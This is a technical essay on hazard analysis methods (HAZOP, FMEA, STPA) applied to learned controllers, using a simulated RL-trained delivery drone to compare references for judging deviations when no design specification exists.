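# Systematic hazard identification for learned AI controllers without a design specification

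## What hazard analysis assumes and what a learned controller lacks

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts identify and record the ways a system could cause harm, so that designers can remove or guard against them. Some form of it is used for chemical plants, aircraft, railways and cars. The established methods were developed for systems designed part by part, and several of the best known work by comparing what a part might do with what its designer intended.

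A learned controller fits that pattern badly. It chooses actions by a rule, called the policy, that is fitted through training instead of written by an engineer. One example is software that steers a drone after millions of steps of practice in simulation. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the policy scores well on a training objective. Engineers choose the objective, the simulator or data, and the size of the network, but nobody chooses what the policy does when the drone meets a particular tree, so no designer's intention exists for that situation.

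### Losses, hazards, causes and deviations

Safety engineers use "loss" and a few other everyday words in narrow senses. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the STPA method, define a loss as something stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, such as a life, a vehicle, a clean river, a mission or a secret. In machine learning, "loss" usually means the number that training minimises. The full phrase "training loss" distinguishes that number from a loss in the safety sense.

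A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, for example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and where the nearest town is, which the plant's engineers do not control. A hazard must also be a state that engineers want never to occur. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

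Brake failure, a hydraulic leak and a distracted operator are causes of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing them as hazards themselves, because a team that starts with brake failure will tend to overlook the ways an aircraft can come too close to something while its brakes are working.

Unlike the other terms, deviation is relative. It is a difference between actual behaviour and a stated reference, so it has no meaning without that reference. Many deviations are harmless, and a system can reach a hazard without deviating from anything its designers wrote down. Leveson and Thomas's examples include the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its landing legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but had left them out of the software requirements. Although no component had failed, the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines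 40 metres above the surface.

### A HAZOP on one node

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, is the method that depends most openly on a stated intent. It comes from the process industry, where the British chemical company ICI laid its basis in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, dates it to the 1970s, perhaps because the first published guide appeared in 1977. The current international guide is the second edition of IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2016, replacing the 2001 edition.

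A HAZOP is a series of meetings. A leader with no responsibility for the plant chairs them, a secretary fills in a worksheet, and the other members are engineers who know the process, its instruments and its commissioning. The team divides the system into nodes, which are specific places such as a pump, a vessel or a length of pipe, and examines them one at a time.

Suppose the node is a pipe in a waterworks that carries chlorine solution from a dosing pump into the water main. The team first writes down the intent, which is for the pipe to deliver between 9 and 11 litres an hour whenever water is flowing in the main. It then picks an attribute of the node, such as flow, and combines it with a guide word, a short prompt for imagining a departure from the intent. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and teams add "early", "late",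 "before" and "after" where timing or order matters. Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow".

The members then ask what could bring the deviation about. Haugen and Rausand's list for "no flow" includes a blockage, a burst pipe, a wrongly fitted return valve and a line that somebody has isolated in error. Next come the consequences and the safeguards already in place. A safeguard may detect the deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating or relieve the plant of its effects. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends an action and names a person to carry it out. Then it moves to another guide word, another attribute and eventually another node. Part of the worksheet might look like this:

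| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No chlorine solution reaches the main | Blockage; valve shut in error | Bacteria survive in the supply | Chlorine monitor with alarm |
| More | Flow above 11 litres an hour | Fault in the flow controller | Customers receive too much chlorine | Trip that stops the pump |
| Reverse | Water runs back into the dosing tank | Pump stops while the main is under pressure | Tank overflows; solution weakens | Non-return valve |
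| Late | Dosing starts after the water does | Delayed start signal | A stretch of untreated water enters the supply | Interlock between pump and main |

Every row depends on the sentence about 9 to 11 litres. The team can write that sentence because it has process flow diagrams, piping and instrumentation diagrams, layout drawings, equipment data sheets, material safety data sheets, heat and material balances, provisional operating instructions, and the procedures for start-up and emergency shut-down. China's HAZOP guideline, *AQ/T 3049—2013* (2013), defines design intent as the range that designers expect or specify for each element and its characteristics.

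This need for documents also determines when a HAZOP takes place. Haugen and Rausand point out that an early study would influence the design most, but the team needs a fairly complete design to work from. In practice, most teams hold the HAZOP as a final check once the detailed design is finished.

### FMEA and STPA

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the components and the ways each can fail (a pump can fail to start, stop midway, leak or run too fast), then trace the effect of each failure upward to the whole system. Where they have failure rates, they combine them into a figure for the system. A component fails when it no longer does what it is required to do, so FMEA also depends on a stated function for each component. FMEA identifies only failures, but Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) observe in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that many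 failure modes contribute to no hazard, while an output that doesn't count as a failure can still endanger the wider system. They propose a broader set of categories for learned components, for use alongside FMEA.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as described by Leveson and Thomas, has four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses, the hazards, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each process and what feedback comes back. Third, they check each command for unsafe control actions, where a hazard results because the command is (1) not given, (2) given, (3) given too early, too late or out of order, or (4) stopped too soon or applied too long. Each entry has to state its context, because an automatic brake command that is normal on landing is dangerous during take-off. Last, the analysts write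 loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could go unexecuted. Because they work from the list of hazards throughout, analysts can question the design intent itself, which a HAZOP team mostly takes as given.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a controller. At each time step the policy receives an observation, such as a set of sensor readings, and outputs an action, such as a motor command. The environment, usually a simulator during training, moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that the developers have programmed to be high when things go well. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted return, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, write as

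$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. These researchers used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. $E$ is the average over the randomness in the simulator and in the policy's choices.

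The algorithm begins with a poor policy, runs it, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Senczyszyn and colleagues ran a widely used version of this scheme, proximal policy optimization, for 20 million time steps. It uses an actor network, which outputs the actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward to expect. That estimate serves as a baseline for measuring whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

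The formula does not state the right action in any given state. Two policies with the same average return are equally good by this measure, whatever each does along the way. A policy can also have a high average return despite rare disasters. Suppose a bold flying style earns 10 extra points on every flight but causes one extra crash per thousand flights, at a penalty of 5,000 points. The penalty averages 5 points per flight, so the bold style still gains 5 points per flight, and training will favour it.

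### The delivery drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a system simple enough to follow through a whole analysis, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research drone. It carries LiDAR (laser ranging), GPS and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Its mission is to take off from a pad, cross open airspace, fly through forest without hitting anything, and deliver a package. The operating requirements are a top speed of 15 m/s, at least 0.25 m between the drone and any obstacle, and delivery within 0.5 m of the target.

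The researchers name four losses: death or injury of a person (L-1), property damage (L-2), damage to or destruction of the drone (L-3), and mission failure (L-4). They identify three hazards: the drone comes closer than the minimum separation to an obstacle or another aircraft (H-1), fails to reach its destination (H-2), or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre (H-3). They also set two constraints, that the drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and that, if it comes closer, something must detect the breach and act to prevent a collision.

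Both constraints concern H-1. Leveson and Thomas derive constraints by inverting hazards, and inverting H-2 and H-3 would add the requirements that the drone reach its destination and that it recover from any manoeuvre it begins. None of the hazards or constraints mentions the speed limit, although a collision at 15 m/s poses a far greater risk of L-1 than one at walking pace. An analyst can find gaps like these by reading a single page, with no knowledge of the neural network.

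In a conventional design, engineers would split the flying into separate modules for interpreting the sensors, planning a path and driving the motors, each with its own objective and tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their policy end to end, so a single learned function maps observations to actions.

### The missing inputs

A HAZOP team could reasonably treat this drone's LiDAR, battery and motors as nodes, because each has a data sheet. The team would have difficulty with the learned policy, which has no design specification.

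A hazard analysis of a learned controller would have no stated intent for any part of the network. The nearest thing is the reward function, which scores results but assigns no purpose to a given layer or parameter. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) call the specification of such a system inductive because developers define it by choosing a data set and a training objective, from which the behaviour follows. They ask what an engineer is supposed to verify against without an explicit specification. Controllers that learn by imitating recorded examples raise the same difficulty. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the specification of a learned component, and says it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible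 input.

The team would also find no separable parts. Leveson and Thomas list four assumptions that must hold before analysts can study parts separately and combine the results: each part operates independently, each behaves the same alone as in the whole, no feedback loops link the parts, and pairwise comparison captures their interactions. These assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but they fail almost everywhere inside a neural network. Training adjusts all the parameters together, so the effect of each depends on the rest, and no boundary inside the network separates avoiding trees from holding altitude.

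A learned controller also has no specified range of correct values. A motor command has physical limits, from zero to full power, but the right command at a given instant depends on the drone's speed, the wind and the position of every nearby branch. Often more than one command is right, since the drone can pass a tree on either side. When the team applies the guide word "more" to thrust, it has no correct value to compare against. It has to use another reference, such as a safety constraint or how a skilled pilot flies.

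The highest-scoring action can be unsafe, so it is a poor substitute for the missing design specification. Smith and colleagues define a learned component's error as its distance from a reference value, which in reinforcement learning can be the optimum under the reward function. They also show that a small error does not guarantee safety. A drone may learn to bank left to avoid a collision, which earns full reward in training. If it then meets another aircraft head-on, where the rules of the air require both to bank right, banking left can cause a crash even though it is optimal under the reward function.

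STPA is less affected by these problems because it uses the list of hazards as its reference. But it still assumes that analysts can identify individual control actions and the contexts in which they occur. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that the decision logic in the drone's policy is spread across the network, and that a naive analysis would have to consider every combination of state and action at once.

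### Why nobody wrote the specification

In many cases the specification is missing because the developers could not have written one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that people turn to machine learning because the function is hard to specify. Their example is recognising a pedestrian. Rules capture the category only partly, and people fill in the rest from examples, so developers train on examples too. A training set is a poor replacement for a specification, which covers an unlimited number of cases, because it covers only the cases in it and need not be representative even of those the system will meet. Training does not count as verification either, because it establishes only that the model fits its training set.

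ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends 83 methods for developing software. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of its verification and testing methods would still work under two conditions, giving double weight to those the standard highly recommends. With no specification but a program that people can read and understand, about half the weighted methods would still work, with scores of 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an unreadable program, the scores were 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing.

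A neural policy usually has both problems, and the two researchers give no score for that combination. If every method ruled out by either problem alone is also ruled out when both are present, the joint scores are at most 0.26 and 0.52. These scores count methods, not the faults each method would catch, and they rest on the researchers' own judgement of which methods still apply. Their report concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, though they expect much of it to apply to other kinds of learning.

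The argument applies better to perception than to control. Engineers have written flight controllers by hand for decades, and following a planned path is easier to specify than what counts as a pedestrian. Senczyszyn and colleagues say the appeal of end-to-end learning is performance, so the missing specification for their drone is partly a choice. A team that wanted clearer nodes could keep some hand-written modules and accept any loss in performance.

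### Where the specification stops

People often say that a learned controller "has no specification", and the phrase covers situations that call for different work.

Some learned controllers have no design specification at all. For example, a team might train a policy to imitate recordings of human pilots and never write down what the aircraft is supposed to achieve or avoid. A HAZOP cannot begin without this information. Getting started takes fairly little work, though, because the first step of STPA is to ask stakeholders which losses they consider unacceptable, and their answers provide at least a list of outcomes to avoid.

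More often, the specification covers the outcomes but not the means of achieving them. Lihou (1990) gives a functional specification for chlorinating drinking water at a waterworks, which is to kill the bacteria and leave a set concentration of chlorine to deal with later contamination. From these outcomes alone, he derives two deviations, bacteria in the reservoir water and excess chlorine at the customer's end, and can list causes for both, such as unexpectedly heavy contamination of the reservoir water. For a waterworks this is an early draft, and the pipes, pumps and flow rates come later, each with its own intent, but for a learned controller the statement of outcomes may be the last specification anyone writes. An analyst can record "package lands 2 m from the target" as a deviation and trace it back to the policy's commands, but no document gives the commands it should have issued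 instead.

Engineers may also have specified everything around the controller in detail, including its sensors, the motors it drives and the airspace it may enter. A HAZOP team can then use ordinary methods to analyse deviations at the controller's boundary, such as a LiDAR signal that is absent, late or wrong. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), engineers can also state the high-level requirements for a learned component completely and trace them up to hazards, although those requirements remain abstract.

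Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can set a safety threshold on the state of the wider system and then apportion it to the learned component, but they leave open how to do this. The drone's outcomes and much of its hardware are specified, but apportioning a threshold to its policy is still difficult. At 15 m/s the drone covers the whole 0.25 m safety margin in about 17 milliseconds, while at 1 m/s it takes a quarter of a second. The largest steering error the margin allows therefore changes from moment to moment with the speed, the wind and the spacing of the trees, and no fixed tolerance on the policy's output would account for this.

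## Choosing the reference against which a deviation is judged

An analyst who cannot say which command a learned controller should have given can still judge its behaviour against one of five main references: the optimum of the training objective, the behaviour that engineers recorded during validation, a safety threshold on the state of the whole system, a human or conventional controller doing the same job, or external rules such as the rules of the air. The same behaviour often deviates from one reference but not another, so the choice affects which behaviours go on the hazard list.

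### Regret and the training optimum

In reinforcement learning, the optimum gives a reference for every action in every state. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest expected discounted return that any policy can earn from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of the action is

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

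In words, regret is the expected reward that the controller gives up by choosing $a$ now, assuming it makes no mistakes later. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $a$ is one of the best actions available. (Researchers also use "regret" for the total reward lost over a whole training run, which is a different quantity.)

Suppose the drone reaches a narrow gap between two trees. Flying through the gap earns 100 points if all goes well, but one attempt in a hundred ends in a collision, which scores −500. The expected return is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 94. Flying around the trees never causes a collision, but it takes longer and earns 90. $V^*(s)$ is therefore 94, so the gap has a regret of zero and the detour has a regret of 4. An analyst who used regret as the reference would record the safe route as the deviation.

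If the collision scored −900 instead, both routes would have an expected return of 90 and zero regret. At least two policies would then be optimal, one that crashes on 1% of attempts and one that never crashes. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common, and ties also arise when the reward omits something that matters. If the reward has no term for people on the ground, two routes of equal length score the same even if one passes over a busy footpath. Comparing a policy with the optimum cannot reveal this fault, because the fault is in the reward itself.

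Large regret usually points to a poorly trained policy, such as one that circles in front of a gap it could easily fly through. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives three reasons why a policy trained to reach a goal may fall short of the optimum: training stopped too early, the policy had to balance that goal against others, or the training environment differed from the real one. All three are worth checking when regret is high.

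An analyst can rarely calculate regret. Finding $V^*$ and $Q^*$ means solving exactly the problem that training solves approximately, and nobody can do that for a drone with continuous positions, speeds and laser readings. The critic network estimates the return that the current policy will earn, which may be well below the best possible, so it can't replace them. A policy trained by imitation may have no reward, so regret is undefined for it.

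### Validation records and safety thresholds

Records from validation, when engineers test a trained policy before release, show how the policy normally behaves. If the drone kept at least 1 m from every tree during 500 validation flights and now passes one at 0.4 m, something has changed, even though 0.4 m breaks no limit. This comparison is good for detecting dataset shift, a difference between training data and operational data. Smith and colleagues divide dataset shift into covariate shift, where the inputs change, prior shift, where the outputs change, and concept shift, where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes. A drone trained in summer would meet covariate shift in winter, because bare branches reflect fewer laser pulses.

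Comparing behaviour with validation records does not reveal a hazard that was already present in validation. If a policy flew too fast over footpaths on every test flight, doing the same in service would not count as a deviation. New behaviour is also not always dangerous. The records do not exist before validation, cover only the conditions that engineers tested, and lose much of their value after retraining, which produces a different policy.

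A safety threshold on the whole system, such as the drone's minimum separation of 0.25 m, is directly linked to a hazard. It applies whether the cause was the policy, a gust or a faulty sensor, but it does not identify which of these was responsible, and it detects the problem late. At 15 m/s, the drone travels 15 m between a command given one second before the breach and the breach itself. Judging the command itself requires a search for unsafe control actions.

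Thresholds also need something measurable. In a simulator, engineers know the position of every branch, but in a real forest the drone may fail to detect a thin branch and calculate too large a separation. Some hazards have no obvious quantity to measure.

### Pilots, conventional controllers and rules

Unlike a threshold, a skilled pilot or a conventional autopilot can supply an actual command to compare against. Engineers can give the learned controller and this reference the same simulated state and compare their outputs at every time step, which will expose strange commands long before a hazard develops.

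This comparison cannot distinguish improvements from mistakes. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, suggest that a learning system might reduce risk in ways no human could have predicted. They also note that the developers of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, could not explain many of its moves in the run-up to its victory over the champion Lee Sedol. Many of those moves would have been deviations if judged against human play. The comparison also misses any error that the pilot and the policy share.

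People are also an inconsistent reference. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), reports an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their labels were consistent. Labelling web pages is very different from flying, but a team that uses pilots as its reference should probably record several pilots, each more than once, to see how much they vary. A reference is sometimes unavailable because no pilot could react fast enough, or because nobody has managed to write a conventional controller.

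External rules are useful as a reference because the developers did not write them and other people rely on them. They can expose a manoeuvre that looks sensible in isolation but conflicts with what another pilot expects. However, they do not cover every situation. Rules for aircraft meeting each other give little guidance on which side of a tree to pass, and an aircraft can still hit a tree during a turn that obeys the rules. If a rule requires a "safe" speed or distance, the analyst must also decide what counts as safe.

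### One manoeuvre under all five references

Suppose the drone is flying at 8 m/s along a forest track when a second drone appears head-on at short range. The policy banks left and passes with 0.6 m to spare, while the other drone holds its course. Suppose also that banking left had the highest expected return, that the validation flights included trees but no aircraft, and that a skilled pilot given the same scene slowed to 3 m/s and banked right.

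| Reference | Standard for this encounter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training optimum | Bank left | No deviation; regret is zero |
| Validation records | No aircraft encounters; trees passed at 1 m or more | No record of this case; clearance is unusually small |
| Safety threshold | Stay at least 0.25 m away | No deviation |
| Skilled pilot | Slow to 3 m/s and bank right | Deviation in speed and direction |
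| Rules of the air | Bank right | Deviation in direction |

The manoeuvre met the safety threshold partly by luck. If the other drone had banked right, as the rules require, both aircraft would have turned towards the same side of the track. An analyst can catch this by applying the threshold to every plausible response of the other drone, instead of to the one flight that took place.

Used in that way, the safety threshold is the best starting point, because it is the only one of the five references defined by a hazard. The pilot, the rules and the validation records are most useful for suggesting situations in which to apply the threshold. Regret is more useful for diagnosing training than for finding hazards.

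### Hazard contribution modes

Smith and colleagues combine several of these references in a scheme of four hazard contribution modes, which are ways the output of a learned component can help put the wider system into a hazardous state. The modes differ in whether the output is expected and whether it is accurate.

Output is expected if the component, given inputs that the system requirements cover, performs at least as well as it did in validation. Output is unexpected if nobody anticipated it and it did not appear in validation. Output is accurate if it is close to the optimum, which may be the correct label, a nearly exact number or the action that maximises reward. The scheme sets three separate limits on the size of the error. The first is the accuracy bound, within which the output counts as accurate. The second is the component's requirement, which less accurate output may still meet,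 but if it does not, the component has failed. The third is the safety threshold, which is independent of the other two and can fall anywhere, including inside the accuracy bound.

To see how the limits interact, suppose the reward-maximising path passes 0.30 m from a tree. The accuracy bound allows an error of 0.10 m either way, the requirement allows 0.20 m, and the safety threshold is a clearance of 0.25 m.

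| Clearance | Error | Accurate? | Meets requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 m | 0.25 m | No | No | Yes |
| 0.45 m | 0.15 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.35 m | 0.05 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.22 m | 0.08 m | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.15 m | 0.15 m | No | Yes | No |
| 0.05 m | 0.25 m | No | No | No |

At a clearance of 0.22 m, the policy is accurate and meets its requirement, but the drone is in a hazardous state. A search only for failures would find just the cases at 0.05 m and 0.55 m, and the 0.55 m case is safe.

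The researchers illustrate each mode with an example:

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane detector trained without roadworks precisely locates markings that should no longer apply, and the car follows them out of its lane |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and a steering correction takes the car across it |
| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision when the rules require it to bank right |
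| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

In the banking example, Smith and colleagues place the two aircraft in uncontrolled airspace shared with human pilots. Banking left was optimal for the reward, so its regret was zero. They trace such cases to unbalanced training data, wrong assumptions in the model of the environment, and validation that covered too few collision angles, aircraft types and speeds.

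They recommend a different response to each mode. For accurate but hazardous output, developers should add the known conditions that precede the hazard to the training data and penalise them in the training objective. For output with error, developers should first derive a valid threshold for the component from the limits on the whole system. Unexpected output is harder to prevent, so the recommendations rely more on monitoring in operation, disengaging the component when it breaches a limit, and running a second, differently built version alongside it.

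The same output can fall into different categories, depending on how it is judged. The lane detector is accurate only if the reference is the old markings. If the reference is the lane that drivers should now follow, its output is wrong and the mode changes to "expected with error". Likewise, an unexpected output becomes expected once someone adds it to the validation tests. The researchers see little difference in kind between the expected and unexpected modes, and they offer the scheme as a guide to thinking, not a complete list. They illustrate it with examples rather than testing it on a working system.

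It is unclear whether anyone has since applied the four modes to a real controller. Five years later, Shahbeigi and Hawkins still found little work that systematically derived safety requirements for learned components or traced them to requirements on the whole system. Researchers at York have since tried to do this for a lane detector, but they sorted its errors into false positives and false negatives instead of the four modes.

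### Scoring a policy between the best and the worst

Regret measures distance from the best policy. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) measure where a policy lies between the best and the worst policies for reaching a chosen outcome. They developed the method for investigating accidents, to judge whether a controller had behaved as if it were aiming for a collision. The analyst attributes the goal to the controller, so any hazard on the list can be used as the goal.

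The method needs a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Probabilistic model checking then calculates the exact probability that a given policy will reach a chosen set of states. It can also find the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. Writing these three probabilities as $P_\pi$, $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$, the intention-quotient at state $s$ is

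$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

The score is 1 when no policy would be more likely to reach the outcome, and 0 when no policy would be less likely to. The denominator is the scope of agency, $\sigma(s)$, which measures how much the controller's choices matter. If $\sigma(s)$ is zero, the score is undefined. If several policies achieve the same maximum probability, the score does not depend on which one the software finds.

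Suppose the attributed goal is the drone's hazard H-1, coming too close to an obstacle. At 10 m from a tree, the highest possible probability of reaching H-1 is 0.90, the lowest is 0.02, and the trained policy's is 0.24. The score is (0.24 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.25, with a scope of 0.88. A moment later, a gust leaves the drone with few options, and the three probabilities become 0.60, 0.50 and 0.59. The score rises to 0.90, but the scope falls to 0.10.

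To score a whole flight, the researchers average the scores, weighting each by its scope. For this flight, the result is (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.98, or about 0.32, so the high score during the gust has little effect. In their experiment, they drew conclusions only when the average scope was at least 0.5. They then counted a score of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The drone's average scope is 0.49 and its score is between the two limits, so this flight would not count as evidence either way.

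Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, near a parked truck that blocks the view. The model had about 120,000 states. On the original collision the car's policy scored 0.73, but the scope was 0.18, too low for a conclusion. They then generated similar collisions by changing the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, the average score rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, enough to conclude that the policy showed evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. Of two other policies, one scored 0.14. The other stayed near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the result was inconclusive.

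This is a fairly easy test. Cano Córdoba explains in a footnote that the collision and the first policy were handcrafted, and that the policy was programmed to hit the pedestrian whenever it could. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover behaviour that somebody deliberately programmed. The collision condition is also odd because, as printed, it counts any state in which the car and pedestrian are within 5 m along either axis, even if they are far apart along the other. The researchers may have meant both axes.

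A low score can be misleading in hazard analysis. If every available policy has at least a 30% chance of a collision, a policy with exactly that chance scores zero. An analyst should read $P_\pi$ alongside the score. The score also depends on which policies are allowed into the comparison. In the car experiment, the researchers excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 m. For the drone, allowing a policy that never leaves the pad would reduce $P_{\min}$ to zero at take-off and make every useful policy look worse.

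The larger obstacle is the model, which has to capture everything relevant to the scenario. A neural policy also has to be translated into the model's states and actions, and the researchers leave open how to do this efficiently. Cano Córdoba's thesis suggests reducing the work by examining only states near the outcome of interest, such as those where the car is already close to a wall.

### Is "deviation" empty without a correct design?

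One could object that none of these comparisons finds a deviation in the HAZOP sense, which is a departure from what the designers intended. Without a correct design, the analyst has to choose a reference, and that choice determines whether the head-on pass in the forest counts as a deviation. The result seems to reflect the analyst's preferences more than any property of the controller.

A worksheet entry such as "drone banks left" has no clear meaning as a deviation until the team adds what the drone should have done and according to whom, so the worksheet needs a column for the reference. Hazards do not need such a reference. Whether the drone came within 0.25 m of a tree is a question of fact, and stakeholders can want to prevent that without knowing how the policy should fly.

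In his guidance on automated driving, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins tells analysts to look for deviations in the behaviour of the whole vehicle and judge which could be hazardous in each operating situation. He lists errors in the functional specification among the possible causes. Since the specification can itself cause a deviation, it cannot be the standard for judging that deviation, so the underlying standard must be the safety of the vehicle's behaviour.

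The 0.25 m limit is also somebody's choice, but people can debate it in terms of rotor size, gusts and likely injuries without knowing anything about the policy. Outcomes can therefore be judged against such a limit even without a design specification. This leaves open how much of a system-level limit to allocate to the controller, and what to do about harms that nobody listed.

### Sharing a threshold out to the controller

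*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to derive a component's share of a system threshold. The system in the study keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s. A learned lane detector passes its results to a lane tracker, which passes them to a conventional steering controller.

The researchers start from the requirement that the car stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a requirement for perception as a whole. The estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the probability of breaking this limit may be at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Their other limits imply about 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last roughly 1.4 seconds.

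They then calculate how accurate the lane detector must be. They use a growth model with an amplification factor of 1.05, because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, and require the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model gives a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. Their final requirement, however, is only 0.889. They attribute the reduction to safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and to offline validation results, but give no calculation for it.

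The relaxed figure permits an error rate of 0.111, about four times the rate Shahbeigi and colleagues derived. It is also hard to reconcile with a later step, which again limits total detection errors to 0.027 when setting requirements for precision and recall. They leave the full derivations to later work, which may resolve this. For now, the component requirements can be traced back to system hazards, but one of the main numbers linking them rests on judgement.

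Deviations are also easier to judge in a lane detector than in a flight policy, because engineers can compare the detector's output with the true position of the markings. A motor command has no such ground truth. And since the drone's policy runs end to end, engineers cannot set a separate limit between perception and control.

One alternative is to ask whether the drone could still stop in time after each command. Suppose it can brake at 10 m/s². It needs 15² / (2 × 10) = 11.25 m to stop from 15 m/s, but only 1.25 m from 5 m/s. With the 0.25 m margin added, a command is unacceptable if it leaves the drone flying at 15 m/s towards a tree less than 11.5 m away, or at 5 m/s towards one less than 1.5 m away. This test needs no fixed tolerance on the policy's output, but it assumes that the drone has detected the tree, responds without delay and has no tailwind. It would also rule out much of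 the fast flying among trees for which a team might want a learned policy.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider a complete specification of a learned component impractical and favour a partial one, supported by monitoring in operation. A stopping-distance rule is a partial specification because it excludes some commands and leaves the policy to choose among the rest.

### Unstated harms and the meaning of "acceptably safe"

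A harm that no stakeholder mentions has no threshold. The drone's four losses cover people, property, the drone and the mission, but not frightening nesting birds or carrying a camera past bedroom windows. A flight could do both and still earn full reward, match the validation records and keep 0.25 m from every obstacle. Comparison with an experienced pilot might catch some of these cases, because the pilot would avoid the windows without being told to.

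Even a complete list of harms would not settle how much risk to accept. Bragg and Habli address this in a draft safety argument, a structured set of claims that developers would support with evidence. The top claim is that the reinforcement learning system is "acceptably safe", a phrase they say must be defined before anyone can support the claim. The claims beneath it are that the system is in a safe configuration, can change its behaviour safely as it learns, and can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. They leave the evidence for these claims to later work. They also assume that the system keeps learning in service, so part of the argument does not apply to a policy frozen before release.

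One open question Bragg and Habli list is whose values should set the standard, since people weigh safety, privacy and liberty differently. Another is whether it is enough for a system's benefits to outweigh its risks. The delivery drone's customers receive the packages while people walking under the route bear much of the danger, so the drone could be unfair to the walkers even if its total benefits outweighed its risks. Bragg and Habli therefore ask for risks and benefits to be distributed fairly among the people affected.

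They also warn that tighter limits do not always make a system safer. A reward that punishes every risk may remove most of the benefit of learning, and restricting what the system can try may prevent it from finding the safest action. They suggest training in simulation, where mistakes harm nobody, but note that the simulator may differ from the real environment, including in the social and human values that apply there.

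Because nobody can foresee every failure of a system that keeps learning, they want it to monitor leading indicators, which are signs that risk is rising before an accident happens. A gradual fall in the drone's average distance from trees might be one such sign. It could reveal a hazard the original analysis missed, provided the team had chosen to measure something the hazard affects.

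## Examining the training objective for missing or wrong intent

The training objective is the closest thing most learned controllers have to a design document. Developers write it deliberately, it usually fits on a page, and an analyst can start examining it before training begins.

The examination has four steps:

1. List every term in the reward with its weight, along with the time limit, the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode.
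2. Ask the developers what each term is for, and write the answer down in ordinary words.
3. For each term, look for behaviour that would score well and violate that intent.
4. Go through the losses and hazards, and mark any that no term covers.

The extra details in the first step affect which behaviour scores best. For example, if a collision ends the flight, it also ends any penalty for taking too long. The objective for a controller trained by imitation is to match recordings, so the team has to ask what the people in them were trying to do and which hazards those people never faced.

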